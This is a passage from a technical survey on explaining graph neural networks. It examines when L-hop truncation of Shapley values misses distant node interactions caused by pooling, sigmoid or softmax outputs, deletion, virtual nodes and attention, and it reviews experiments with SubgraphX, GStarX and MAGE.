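| Total | 10 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 10 |

The 1-hop truncation, which SubgraphX and SAME would use here, loses 3.2 of the 10 units. The distant pair accounts for only 0.8 of this, and the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4} account for the other 2.4. Each of these two pairs has an interaction of 1.2 and lies within a single receptive field. The 2-hop truncation, which is always exact for a one-layer network with a linear readout, recovers both pairs and loses only the 0.8.

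The Myerson values add up to 10, but they shift 0.4 from each end node to the middle nodes. Half of this shift comes from the distant pair, whose interaction the Myerson value divides among all four nodes. The other half comes from the pairs two hops apart, whose interaction it divides among the pair and the node between them.

The same calculation works for any output function $g$ after sum or mean pooling. Let $z_0$ be the pooled vector when every node is masked, and let $a$ and $b$ be the changes caused by unmasking node $i$ alone and node $j$ alone. If the two nodes share no receptive field, their effects on the pooled vector simply add up, so

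$$m(\{i,j\}) = g(z_0 + a + b) - g(z_0 + a) - g(z_0 + b) + g(z_0).$$

If the pooled vector is a single number and both nodes change it in the same direction, the interaction is positive where $g$ curves upwards, negative where it curves downwards, and zero where it is straight.

Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, use this curvature to measure how far apart interacting nodes are. For a graph prediction $y$, they take the mixed second derivative for each pair of nodes and weight it by the distance between them:

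$$\hat\eta_u = \frac{\sum_v \left|\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_u \partial x_v}\right| d(u,v)}{\sum_v \left|\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_u \partial x_v}\right|}.$$

In the four-node example, the derivative for nodes 1 and 4 is 0.8, the same as their Möbius interaction, and the range $\hat\eta_1$ is 1.5 hops. The derivative and the Möbius interaction can also differ, because the derivative describes small changes in the features, while masking is a large change.

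Two nodes can interact through an output network that uses ReLU, even though ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at its corner, where it does not exist. Suppose the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-3)$. Node 1 or node 4 alone brings $s$ to 2, which gives an output of 0. Together they bring $s$ to 4, which gives an output of 1, so their interaction is 1.

A non-linear output network does not always create distant interactions. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(s+1)$, every coalition falls on the same linear piece, so the output is linear in $s$ across all coalitions. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-9)$, the output is 1 if all four nodes are unmasked and 0 otherwise. No pair interacts, but the full set has an interaction of 1, which a test limited to pairs would miss. In the squared example, no group of more than two nodes interacts.

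The order of the steps also matters. If the network squares each embedding before adding them up, the output is $(h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2 + h_4^2)/10$. The interaction of nodes 1 and 4 is then zero because no embedding depends on both. A network can therefore apply any non-linear function to each embedding separately before sum pooling and keep distant interactions at zero, as long as the later steps are linear. Muschalik and colleagues leave open which non-linear readouts have this property. This is a modest answer, because such a function amounts to an extra layer without message passing.

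### Max pooling

Max pooling creates interactions because it keeps only the largest node value in each entry of the pooled vector. Suppose two distant nodes each produce a value of 1 and all others produce 0. Once one of the two is present, the other adds nothing to the maximum, as in the earlier example where either NO₂ group was enough for the prediction. Their interaction is −1, and a truncation gives each node 1 instead of its Shapley value of 1/2. With five such nodes, all far apart, the exact values are 1/5 each, but the truncated values add up to 5 although the output is 1. Max pooling also creates interactions among larger groups. Among these five nodes, the interaction is −1 for every pair, +1 for every group of three, −1 for every group of four and +1 for all five.

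If the two nodes produce different nonnegative values, $a$ and $b$, the interaction is $-\min(a,b)$. For values of 3 and 1, the interaction is −1 and the Shapley values are 2.5 and 0.5. The node with the smaller value has a positive Shapley value even though masking it in the complete graph does not change the output.

In a real network, this competition takes place separately in each coordinate of the embedding. If a linear layer with weights $w_c$ follows the pooling, and all other embeddings are zero, the interaction of the two nodes is

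$$m = -\sum_c w_c \min(a_c, b_c).$$

Nodes whose embeddings are large in different coordinates therefore barely interact, while similar nodes, such as the nitrogen atoms of two NO₂ groups, can interact strongly. The interaction is positive if the shared coordinates have negative weights. Masked atoms can also affect the maximum, because their embeddings are still pooled. If they already produce a high value in some coordinate, unmasking a node may not change the maximum in that coordinate.

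The molecule classifiers of Yuan and colleagues used max pooling, which keeps only the largest node value in each of 128 coordinates. Their Graph-SST2 network also used max pooling. For BA-2Motifs they used average pooling, which is linear under masking, but the Shapley game was still nonlinear because its values were probabilities.

### Logits and probabilities

In a classifier with two classes, the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a logit $z$ into a probability. Suppose two distant nodes each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0. The logit is 2 with either node and 4 with both, so the interaction on the logit scale is zero. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5, 0.881 and 0.982, which gives an interaction of

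$$0.982 - 0.881 - 0.881 + 0.5 \approx -0.28.$$

The network and its weights are the same in both cases. The only difference is which of its outputs one chooses to explain.

The interaction also depends on where the logit starts. In every row of this table, each node adds exactly 2 to the logit.

| Logit with both masked | Probability: neither, one, both | Interaction | Shapley value of each | Value with the other masked |
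|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018, 0.119, 0.500 | 0.280 | 0.241 | 0.101 |
| −2 | 0.119, 0.500, 0.881 | 0 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| 0 | 0.500, 0.881, 0.982 | −0.280 | 0.241 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 0.881, 0.982, 0.998 | −0.086 | 0.058 | 0.101 |

The sigmoid curves upwards below 0 and downwards above it, which explains the change of sign. Truncation gives each node less than half of its Shapley value in the first row and 58% too much in the third. It happens to be correct in the second row because the two curved parts cancel out.

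With three or more classes, the predicted class's softmax probability also depends on the other classes' logits. Suppose the predicted class has a logit of 2 and two other classes have logits of 0, so its probability is 0.79. If a node's only effect is to raise one of the other logits to 2, the probability falls to 0.47. The node is a dummy player in the game based on the predicted class's logit but an important player in the game based on its probability. Taking the logarithm of the probability doesn't restore additivity. In the two-node example with a starting logit of 0, the interaction in log-probability is about −0.46.

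Muschalik and colleagues prefer the logit because contributions add up on that scale. The probability is easier to interpret and is also what fidelity measures. Both choices are valid. The interaction of −0.28 is a real property of the probability, since the second node makes little difference to it once the network is confident.

### Masking features and deleting nodes

Mean pooling is linear under masking because masking doesn't change the number of nodes. In a graph of four nodes, suppose two distant nodes each produce a value of 1 when unmasked and all other values are zero. The mean is 1/4 with one of them unmasked and 1/2 with both, so they do not interact.

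Deleting absent nodes instead changes the denominator, so the mean is 1 with either node alone or with both. If the empty graph counts as 0, the two nodes' interaction is −1, as with max pooling. Under deletion, even a node whose embedding is always zero affects the output, because its presence increases the denominator.

Deletion can also change the embeddings, as cutting edges does in GraphSVX, and extend a node's effect from $L$ to $L+1$ hops. In a graph convolutional network, the message between neighbours $i$ and $j$ is weighted by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of $i$ plus one, so the weight increases when either node loses a neighbour.

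The four-node path shows how this produces a distant interaction. Take one graph convolutional layer without learned weights or a non-linear function, set all features to 1, and use sum pooling. The message between nodes 2 and 3 has the weight $1/\sqrt{d_2 d_3}$. The presence of node 1 raises $d_2$ from 2 to 3, and the presence of node 4 does the same for $d_3$. Since the message travels in both directions, the interaction of the four nodes is

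$$m(\{1,2,3,4\}) = 2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\right)^2 \approx 0.034.$$

This interaction is nonzero but less than 1% of the full output of 3.97. With masking, the weights stay fixed and the interaction disappears. Deletion can therefore weaken the locality result without making it useless, because in this kind of network with sum pooling and a linear output layer, every interacting set still lies within $L+1$ hops of some node.

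Muschalik and colleagues state that their method works with any way of removing nodes, provided that removing nodes outside the receptive field of $i$ leaves the embedding of $i$ unchanged. Masking with a fixed baseline meets this condition, but recalculating the baseline from the unmasked nodes violates it, because unmasking one node would then change the features of masked nodes throughout the graph.

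A fixed baseline can still change the size of an interaction. In the four-node example with the squared output, masking a feature with the value $b$ instead of 0 gives

$$m(\{1,4\}) = 0.8\,(1-b)^2.$$

With $b = 0.5$, the interaction falls to 0.2. With $b = 1$, masking has no effect and every Shapley value is zero. This would happen on BA-2Motifs with the baseline that Muschalik and colleagues propose, which is the average of the node features over the graph. Yuan and colleagues give every node in BA-2Motifs the same features, so the average equals the original features.

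Masked graphs also differ from the training data. A vector of zeros represents an atom of no element, and an average represents a mixture of several. This matters most for interactions within small groups of atoms. Calculating the interaction of two atoms in a 30-atom molecule requires masking at least 28 atoms in every run, so the result depends on how the output network responds to pooled vectors that may never have occurred in training. Shapley values depend less on these heavily masked graphs because they average over coalitions of all sizes. A large interaction between distant atoms can therefore correctly describe the game and still reveal little about how the network processes ordinary molecules.

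### Parts that remove the L-hop limit

*Learn When and Where to Connect* (2026) describes three reasons ordinary message passing has difficulty with tasks that depend on distant nodes. Information does not travel far enough if there are too few layers, and the embeddings become too similar to tell apart if there are too many. A fixed-size vector may also be too small to hold the information from a large receptive field.

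Bamberger and colleagues observe that most remedies shorten the distances in the graph, for example by adding edges before training or using layers that reach several hops at once. The locality proof still covers these networks if one measures distances on the new graph or counts each layer's full reach. Other parts connect all nodes or compare them with each other, and the table gives the step of the proof that fails for each. By Theorem 3.3, an embedding depends only on its receptive field, and Proposition 3.6 extends this to the output of a linear readout.

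| Part | What it does | Where the proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual node | Exchanges messages with every node in the graph | Theorem 3.3, for distances in the original graph |
| Global attention | Gives each node a weighted average over all nodes | Theorem 3.3, in the first such layer |
| Whole-graph normalisation | Rescales each vector using statistics of all nodes | Theorem 3.3, from the first normalisation on |
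| Attention pooling | Weights each embedding relative to all the others | Proposition 3.6 |
| Hierarchical pooling | Merges or drops nodes in several stages | Proposition 3.6 |

A non-linear readout or a learned pooling step at the end of a network affects only graph predictions. If Theorem 3.3 fails, however, nodes beyond $L$ hops are no longer dummy players for a node prediction either, so it is wrong to discard them as GraphSVX does.

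### Virtual nodes

A virtual node is an extra node connected to all the others, so any two nodes are at most two hops apart. In the first layer it collects the other nodes' features, and in the second it sends a message back. Theorem 3.3 still holds for the enlarged graph, but with two layers every receptive field contains all the nodes, so the theorem no longer rules out any interaction.

Suppose a virtual node adds up the four features of the path 1–2–3–4. In the second layer, each ordinary node takes this sum, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. With only node 1 or only node 4 unmasked, all embeddings are 0. With both unmasked, the sum is 2 and all four embeddings are 1. Sum pooling over the ordinary nodes then gives an output of 4, so nodes 1 and 4 have an interaction of 4 even though the readout is linear.

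Virtual nodes also undermine the argument for crediting only connected nodes. If the virtual node always stays in the graph, every coalition is connected through it. The graph-restricted game is then the same as the original game, so the Myerson value equals the Shapley value. A method that uses only the original edges would leave out these connections.

Recent designs differ in how quickly they spread information. *Virtual Nodes based Heterogeneous Graph Convolutional Neural Network* (2025) covers graphs with several types of node, such as authors and papers. It links the nodes of each type to virtual nodes for that type, and links those to a central one. A message can travel between any two nodes in four steps, and the network has four layers. *Extending the RANGE of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adds several "master nodes", which collect information from the whole graph after a message-passing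 step and immediately send it back. One such step connects all nodes.

Between layers, *Learn When and Where to Connect* uses the current node vectors to choose the virtual nodes and their connections. Masking changes the node features, so it can also change these connections. GraphSHAP-IQ's method of listing the permitted sets from the original graph before running the network would therefore not work here.

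### Global attention and normalisation

Graph transformers use global attention, in which each node's new vector is a weighted average over all nodes. The weights depend on the features and add up to 1, so increasing one weight reduces the others. Suppose that in a graph of four nodes, an unmasked node has the value 1 and a relative weight of 3, while a masked node has the value 0 and a relative weight of 1. With $k$ nodes unmasked, the average is

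$$\frac{3k}{3k + (4-k)},$$

which is 0 for $k=0$, 0.5 for $k=1$ and 0.75 for $k=2$. Every pair of nodes has an interaction of $0.75 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0 = -0.25$, regardless of the distance between them. A graph attention network is different despite its name. Each node in it averages only over its neighbours, so the locality theorem applies.

Whole-graph normalisation has a similar effect. One common form subtracts the average over all nodes from each node's vector and divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction alone creates distant interactions if a non-linear function follows it. Suppose a graph has four nodes, each with a feature of 1 when unmasked and 0 when masked, and the network subtracts the mean, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The output with $k$ nodes unmasked is $k(1-k/4)$, which is 0.75 for one node and 1 for two, so any two nodes have an interaction of $1 - 2(0.75)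 = -0.5$.

Other forms of normalisation are harmless. Rescaling each node's vector to length 1 uses only that vector. Batch normalisation, which the networks of Muschalik and colleagues apply after every message-passing layer, uses averages over many graphs during training. After training, it normally uses stored averages, so it applies the same fixed scaling to every node. If someone leaves the network in training mode while explaining it, the averages depend on which nodes are masked, and the proof fails.

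### Learned pooling

Attention pooling applies the weighted average from the attention example to the final embeddings. Each embedding is still local, but the weights must add up to 1, so each weight depends on all the embeddings and distant nodes can again have an interaction of −0.25. If each weight instead depends only on its node's own embedding and the network adds up the weighted embeddings, every term depends on a single receptive field, so the pooling step creates no distant interactions even though it is non-linear.

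Hierarchical pooling reduces the graph in stages. Some versions keep only the highest-scoring nodes. If a layer keeps two nodes, unmasking a third with a higher score can displace a node at the other end of the molecule. DiffPool, one of the architectures that Errica and colleagues compared, instead assigns each node to several groups in learned proportions. A group's vector is the sum of its members' embeddings, weighted by these proportions. Since a node's proportions depend only on its surroundings, this first step creates no interactions between distant nodes. They appear when the next layer applies a non-linear function to a group that contains nodes from different parts of the graph.

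### How common these parts are

Most GNNs still appear to do without virtual nodes or global attention. Bamberger and colleagues describe message passing as the most widely used framework for GNNs, though they give no figures for how many networks combine it with these additions. They also point out that only benchmark results support many of the additions, and that other researchers have questioned whether a popular benchmark requires long-range information.

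Researchers are nevertheless developing these parts, especially virtual nodes. *Fast and Distributed Equivariant Graph Neural Networks by Virtual Node Learning* (2025) also uses several virtual nodes to pass global messages in networks for geometric data. *Learn When and Where to Connect* reports better results than 28 other methods on nine datasets, covering both node and graph predictions. These papers show what designers are trying, but they are weak evidence about which networks people use and want to explain.

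Virtual nodes are of interest partly because they require less computation than having every node exchange messages with every other. With a virtual node, the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of nodes, while in the all-to-all approach it grows with the square of that number. *Chi-Geometry* (2025) compares the two approaches on predicting chirality, the "handedness" of a molecule, which can depend on distant atoms. The virtual node was less accurate than all-to-all message passing, but at intermediate distances it did better than the other models whose computation grows in proportion to the number of nodes. In tasks like this one, the designer wants the network to learn distant interactions, so an explanation that assumes there are none could omit the information the virtual node was meant to provide.

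## What experiments show about the neglected interactions

Muschalik and colleagues found interactions outside the receptive fields in a trained molecule classifier with a non-linear readout, but they did not report how much these interactions change the atoms' Shapley values. Estimates of the error from ignoring them therefore have to rely on less direct evidence, such as experiments that compare a shortcut with a fuller calculation.

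### Linear and deep readouts on Mutagenicity

Muschalik and colleagues trained two graph convolutional networks on Mutagenicity, each with two layers. One had a linear readout, and the other passed the pooled vector through a two-layer perceptron with one non-linear step. They describe the two networks' performance as comparable but don't give the accuracies.

With the perceptron, atoms that shared no receptive field had non-zero Möbius interactions. The interactions overall also differed substantially from those of the linear version. The perceptron may not explain all of this difference, because the two networks were trained separately and their message-passing layers therefore also have different weights. But it must be the source of the interactions between atoms that share no receptive field, since node embeddings cannot contain such interactions.

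Simpler explanations of the two networks looked similar. These were pair scores, which combine all the Möbius interactions that include a given pair of atoms:

$$\Phi(i,j) = \sum_{S \supseteq \{i,j\}} \frac{m(S)}{|S|-1}.$$

The explanations for both networks identified the NO₂ group as the sign of mutagenicity. This supports ignoring distant interactions. A linear readout gives every pair more than four hops apart a score of exactly zero, so the explanations would have differed if the perceptron had produced large scores for such pairs.

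However, small pair scores can hide large interactions. In the earlier max-pooling example with five distant nodes, every pair score is −0.25 because positive and negative interactions largely cancel out, yet the truncation gives each node five times its Shapley value. A truncation can therefore work well for one network and badly for another with similar pair scores.

The choice of molecules may also have kept distant interactions small. Muschalik and colleagues report using only the 1,768 of Mutagenicity's 4,337 molecules whose labels match the presence or absence of known toxic groups, such as NO₂ and NH₂. A network can classify these molecules by detecting a single small group. Combinations of distant atoms might matter more for the excluded molecules.

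The comparison covers only one dataset and one type of network, and it illustrates the result without averaging an error over many molecules. Such an average would take a lot of computation, because GraphSHAP-IQ is not exact for a network with a perceptron readout, and exact interactions therefore require the network's output for every coalition of atoms. A molecule of 14 atoms has 16,384 coalitions, and one of 30 atoms has about a billion. Exact tests are therefore easiest on small molecules, where receptive fields cover most of the atoms and leave few distant groups to measure.

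### L-Shapley with a linear readout

An $L$-hop truncation can be wrong even with a linear readout. A comparison of approximation methods by Muschalik and colleagues gives some evidence that this matters in trained networks. They took ten graphs of 30 to 40 nodes from each of the Mutagenicity, PROTEINS and BZR datasets, calculated exact values for two-layer networks with linear readouts, and then measured each method's mean squared error.

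L-Shapley performed poorly in this comparison, though Muschalik and colleagues show its errors only in charts, without stating them as numbers. They enlarged L-Shapley's neighbourhoods until it had used more model runs than GraphSHAP-IQ and kept the last estimates, so a shortage of runs does not explain the result.

The budget determined how far L-Shapley reached, so it is difficult to isolate the error of truncating at two hops, the distance SubgraphX would use for these networks. L-Shapley may have covered less than two hops at small budgets, which would make it look worse than SubgraphX's rule, and more than two at the largest budgets.

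The comparison nevertheless points to a practical weakness of the $L$-hop truncation. To score every node, it needs the network's output for every subset of every $L$-hop neighbourhood, and GraphSHAP-IQ runs the network on exactly these sets. For the 30-atom molecule from Mutagenicity, the same 7,693 outputs can give either truncated values or, with a linear readout, exact ones, so the truncation saves no model runs if the outputs are stored and reused.

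Strong interactions between atoms more than $L$ hops apart are also plausible in real molecules. In pyridine, a ring with one nitrogen atom, Muschalik and colleagues found the strongest negative pair scores between carbons on opposite sides of the ring, three bonds apart. In a two-layer network, such a pair shares a receptive field, but a two-hop truncation would omit its interaction.

Other tasks involve little interaction at any distance. Muschalik and colleagues also trained a three-layer network with a linear readout to predict how chlorine spreads through a 32-node model of Hanoi's water system. The predicted chlorine levels depended mostly on the individual effects of nodes. Truncation would do little harm in such a case, because it changes a node's score only by leaving out interactions.

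### How interactions change with distance

Message passing tends to weaken a node's influence with every hop, so distant interactions that arise inside the embeddings are likely to be weak. Interactions that arise in the readout need not weaken with distance at all.

The difference is visible in a ring of 30 nodes, where each node's feature is 1 when the node is unmasked and 0 when it is masked. A two-layer graph convolutional network with no non-linear step between the layers twice replaces each node's value with the average of that value and its two neighbours' values. In a node's final value, its own feature has a weight of 3/9, each feature one hop away has a weight of 2/9, and each feature two hops away has a weight of 1/9.

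One version of the network adds up the squares of these final values. Another squares their sum and divides the result by 30. Both versions output 30 for the full graph and give every node a Shapley value of 1. Only single nodes and pairs have non-zero interactions.

| | Squaring before pooling | Squaring after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction at 1 hop | 0.395 | 0.067 |
| Interaction at 2 hops | 0.247 | 0.067 |
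| Interaction at 3 hops | 0.099 | 0.067 |
| Interaction at 4 hops | 0.025 | 0.067 |
| Interaction at 5 or more hops | 0 | 0.067 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1 | 1 |
| 2-hop truncated value | 0.877 | 0.167 |
| 4-hop truncated value | 1 | 0.300 |

When the squaring comes before pooling, the readout is linear, interactions fade quickly, and the two-hop truncation loses 12% of each node's value. When it comes after pooling, every pair of nodes interacts equally, and the truncation loses 83%. Bamberger and colleagues' range measure, the average distance weighted by interaction strength, is 1.3 hops for the first version and 7.5 for the second.

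Each interaction in the second version equals only about 0.2% of the network's output, and neighbours in the other version interact six times as strongly. The error is large because each node has 21 partners five or more hops away. Showing that individual distant interactions are small is therefore not enough to justify ignoring all of them.

Squaring the whole sum is an extreme case. If 90% of the output were linear and 10% came from squaring the sum, the two-hop truncation would give each node 0.917, an error of about 8%. How much a trained network resembles either case depends on its weights.

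One can also limit the interaction of two distant nodes by how much each affects the output. Consider a classifier with two classes whose logit is a linear function of the pooled vector. If unmasking the nodes separately changes the logit by $a$ and $b$, their interaction on the probability scale satisfies

$$|m(\{i,j\})| \le \frac{|a|\,|b|}{6\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.096\,|a|\,|b|,$$

because the second derivative of the sigmoid is never larger than $1/(6\sqrt{3})$ in absolute value. Two atoms that each change the logit by 0.1 have an interaction of at most 0.001. For two groups that each change it by 2, the limit is 0.38, and the earlier example with a starting logit of 0 reached 0.28.

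A similar limit applies to a two-layer perceptron that uses ReLU. Let $u_k$ be the weights from the pooled vector to hidden unit $k$, and $v_k$ the weight from that unit to the output. If the two distant nodes change the pooled vector by $a$ and $b$, which are now vectors, then

$$|m(\{i,j\})| \le \sum_k |v_k| \min\big(|u_k^\top a|,\ |u_k^\top b|\big).$$

A ReLU's output changes by no more than its input does, so two nodes can interact strongly only if both have a large effect on the same hidden unit.

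These limits suggest that pairs of ordinary carbon atoms, which have little effect alone, will usually interact weakly across a molecule. Two NO₂ groups can interact much more strongly because each has a large and similar effect on the prediction, so the assumption is least safe for the groups that an explanation is supposed to identify.

### SubgraphX with and without its truncation

The most direct experimental support for the truncation comes from Yuan and colleagues, who compared SubgraphX with an untruncated version on 50 BBBP molecules. Max pooling and the use of probabilities made distant interactions possible in this test.

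| Version | Players | Samples per score | Seconds per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | Nodes within 3 hops | 100 | 77.8 | 0.55 |
| Without truncation | All nodes | 1,000 | 865.4 | 0.53 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that their approximation is effective and efficient, since it was 11 times faster with similar fidelity. But the slower version took ten times as many samples, which accounts for almost all of the difference in time. The slower version took only about 11% longer per sample, which makes sense because both versions run the network on the complete graph twice for every sample.

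The full version used 1,000 samples because it draws from all the nodes in the graph. However, more players do not necessarily require more samples. The error of an average depends on how much the sampled contributions vary, and with 100 samples the standard error is at most 0.1 for both versions. At the measured speed, the full version with 100 samples would take about 87 seconds per molecule. Its scores would be noisy, but they would estimate the full Shapley value.

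The truncation may also have removed few atoms, since three hops reach far in a molecule of 25 atoms. The running times support this, because the version that enumerated every coalition within three hops took more than ten hours per molecule, at least 460 times as long as SubgraphX with its 100 samples.

If running time is proportional to the number of coalitions, and both versions scored a similar number of candidates, the enumeration averaged more than 46,000 coalitions per score. Some candidates must then have had at least 16 other atoms within three hops. Those atoms and the candidate would together make up most of an average molecule, so the two versions in the table were calculating nearly the same score for these candidates.

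The fidelity figures are not precise enough to show a small difference either. If fidelity varied between molecules with a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, an average over 50 molecules would have a standard error of about 0.04, twice the difference between the versions. The method's settings mattered more, since fidelity on these molecules reached 0.66 in the pruning test, which used explanations of fewer than 15 atoms.

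Fidelity tests only the choice of nodes and depends on how the network responds to unusual inputs, so even a precise result would not show that the scores were correct. In one example from Bui and colleagues, an image of the digit 8 was converted into a graph, and several methods produced explanations that had high fidelity but did not resemble the digit.

A variant of fidelity that reduces this problem can change the ranking of methods. It removes or keeps random parts of the explanation and the rest of the graph, which makes the altered graphs less unusual. For a graph convolutional network on GraphSST2, Bui and colleagues found that GStarX scored higher than GradCAM on ordinary fidelity (0.273 to 0.253) but lower on the variant (0.161 to 0.169). A difference of 0.02 in fidelity is therefore weak evidence about the truncation.

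### Testing the connectivity restriction

*GStarX* argues that ignoring distant combinations can be an advantage, because averaging over many coalitions with faraway carbon atoms can obscure the contribution of an NO₂ group. This argument partly undermines itself, since the carbon atoms can obscure the group's contribution only if they interact with it or if the network responds erratically to unusual graphs. Otherwise, the contribution would be the same with or without them, and averaging would not change it.

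Bui and colleagues tested a connectivity restriction with a better measure of score accuracy than fidelity. They used image classifiers instead of GNNs and divided each of 50 images into 49 patches, treating neighbouring patches as connected. They then added up the scores in a group of patches and compared the total with the network's actual response to keeping only that group in one test and to removing it in the other.

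The table gives the average error of these predictions, so lower is better. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, which combines information from nearby parts of an image. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, in which all patches can exchange information directly.

| Scores | ResNet50, group kept | ResNet50, group removed | ViT-B/16, group kept | ViT-B/16, group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.065 |
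| Myerson | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| Shapley-Taylor pairs | 0.060 | 0.110 | 0.062 | 0.105 |
| Myerson-Taylor pairs | 0.056 | 0.108 | 0.032 | 0.075 |

The Myerson value predicted the responses as well as the Shapley value. With pair scores, the restriction reduced the error, most clearly for the transformer, where it might have been expected to increase the error most because a transformer can combine distant patches.

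This result may not hold for molecules, because an object in a photograph usually covers neighbouring patches, whereas a molecule can have two toxic groups at opposite ends. The scores were also estimated from random samples. The Shapley-Taylor index includes many more disconnected combinations, so noise may explain part of its larger error. Finally, the test measures how well scores predict the response to groups of patches, not how close they are to exact Shapley values.

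### Scores based only on neighbouring nodes

In another experiment, Bui and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring interactions beyond one hop. MAGE normally searches for motifs using scores for all pairs of nodes. They replaced these with scores for individual edges, so two nodes without a shared edge had a score of zero. They took the edge scores from GNNExplainer and from EdgeShaper, which treats edges as players and calculates their Shapley values.

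| Dataset | Measure | GNNExplainer edges | EdgeShaper edges | Myerson-Taylor pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | F1 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| BA-HouseGrid | F1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Mutagenic | AMI | 0.06 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Benzene | AMI | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| GraphSST2 | Fidelity | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

The Myerson-Taylor scores did better on all five datasets. Bui and colleagues attribute this to the scores' ability to capture interactions between nodes several hops apart. In a benzene ring, for example, only six of the 15 pairs of atoms share a bond.

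Part of the improvement probably has another cause. The motif search is designed for scores that add up to a group's contribution, and edge scores do not have this property. On Mutagenic, adding the search lowered EdgeShaper's AMI from 0.70 to 0.59.

The experiment also covers fairly short distances. The furthest atoms in a benzene ring are three hops apart, and in any network with at least two layers, some node's receptive field contains both. The results support including interactions at two or three hops in an explanation, but the experiment does not test whether nodes too far apart to share a receptive field also interact.

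### Which networks the original experiments explained

The readouts in the original experiments determine whether distant interactions could have affected the results. Yuan and colleagues list the pooling function for each of their five graph classifiers, all of which had three layers.

| Dataset | Type of network | Pooling | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Graph convolutional network | Maximum | 0.92 |
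| MUTAG | Graph isomorphism network | Maximum | 1.00 |
| BBBP | Graph convolutional network | Maximum | 0.863 |
| Graph-SST2 | Graph attention network | Maximum | 0.881 |
| BA-2Motifs | Graph convolutional network | Average | 0.99 |

Four of the five networks therefore had a non-linear pooling step. The guarantee for linear readouts did not cover the fifth either, because Yuan and colleagues explained probabilities.

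The other methods differ in the output they explain and in how they treat nodes outside a coalition. Both choices affect whether distant interactions can occur.

| Method | Value of a coalition | Absent nodes | Could the readout rule out distant interactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | Probability | Features set to zero | No |
| SAME | Not specified | Features set to zero | Only with logits and a linear readout |
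| GStarX | Probability minus its average over the dataset | Deleted | No |
| MAGE | Probability or logit | Deleted | Only with logits and a suitable readout, such as sum pooling and one linear layer |

Subtracting the average probability, as GStarX does, only adds a constant and leaves the non-linearity of the softmax in place.

Bui and colleagues don't describe the pooling or output layers of the GNNs they explained with MAGE, but they took the models from the code library in which Yuan and colleagues published SubgraphX, so some may have similar readouts. On BA-2Motifs, they explained the same trained graph convolutional network, which uses average pooling. Since MAGE deletes absent nodes, averaging creates interactions between disconnected pieces even on the logit scale. The connectivity restriction still helped find the correct motif, which is further evidence that finding a motif does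 not require an accurate account of all interactions.

Some of these datasets have graphs small enough for researchers to measure the error directly. Sentences in Graph-SST2 average about ten words, and a ten-word sentence has 1,024 coalitions. SubgraphX uses more model runs than that to compare 12 candidates at a single step of its search. Molecules in MUTAG average 18 atoms, which gives about 262,000 coalitions, roughly as many as the runs Bui and colleagues report for one SubgraphX explanation on Mutagenic. Researchers could therefore calculate exact Shapley values for an average graph in either dataset with an amount of computation they already use.

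## Checking the assumption and explaining models that violate it

If a network has a linear readout and no part that connects the whole graph, explaining its logit by masking features gives distant interactions of zero, so they need no test. For other networks, Muschalik and colleagues advise evaluating the assumption carefully. The checks below are derived from their definitions and are not published procedures with a track record.

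The check that needs the least computation is to mask a single node, run the network and record which node embeddings change. A change more than $L$ hops from the masked node reveals a virtual node, global attention or normalisation across the graph. Testing every atom of a 30-atom molecule takes 31 runs, including one with nothing masked. The check can miss effects that appear only when several nodes are masked, and it does not test the readout.

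### Calculating every interaction on a small graph

A graph of 20 nodes has $2^{20}$ coalitions, or about a million. At a thousand runs per second, the network can process all of them in about 17 minutes. The Möbius formula then gives every interaction, and one can calculate how much of their total absolute size lies outside the receptive fields:

$$\text{outside share} = \frac{\sum_{S \notin \mathcal{I}} |m(S)|}{\sum_{S \neq \emptyset} |m(S)|}.$$

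In the four-node example with the squared output, the share is 0.8 out of 10, or 8%. In the max-pooling example with five distant nodes, it is 26 out of 31, or 84%.

The share does not show how wrong the node scores are, because interactions with opposite signs can cancel within a score. The same outputs also give the error for each node if one ignores everything outside the receptive fields:

$$e_i = \sum_{S \ni i,\ S \notin \mathcal{I}} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

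In the four-node example, this error is 0.4 for each end node, a fifth of its Shapley value, and zero for each middle node.

One can also find where the interactions arise, without further runs, by saving the pooled vector, the logit and the probability from every run. If the pooled vector has no distant interactions but the logit does, the output network creates them. If only the probability has them, the softmax creates them.

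The calculation needs double precision. Computing the interaction of all 20 nodes means adding and subtracting a million outputs, each with a small rounding error. In single precision, the total error over all sets can exceed the prediction itself, so a network with a linear readout would appear to violate the theorem.

The main weakness of this check is that it is limited to small graphs. In a graph of 20 nodes, a three-layer network may have few sets of nodes outside its receptive fields, so a small share from those sets is weak evidence about larger graphs. Long, thin graphs are a more demanding test than compact ones.

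### Comparing the prediction with the permitted interactions

All Möbius interactions together add up to the prediction. On a larger graph, one can therefore calculate only the interactions inside the receptive fields, as GraphSHAP-IQ does, and compare their sum with the actual output:

$$\nu(N) - \sum_{S \in \mathcal{I}} m(S) = \sum_{S \notin \mathcal{I}} m(S).$$

The gap on the left equals the sum of all interactions outside the receptive fields. For the 30-atom molecule from Mutagenicity, the check takes 7,694 runs, one more than GraphSHAP-IQ needs. In the four-node example, the permitted interactions add up to 9.2 and the output is 10, so the gap is 0.8.

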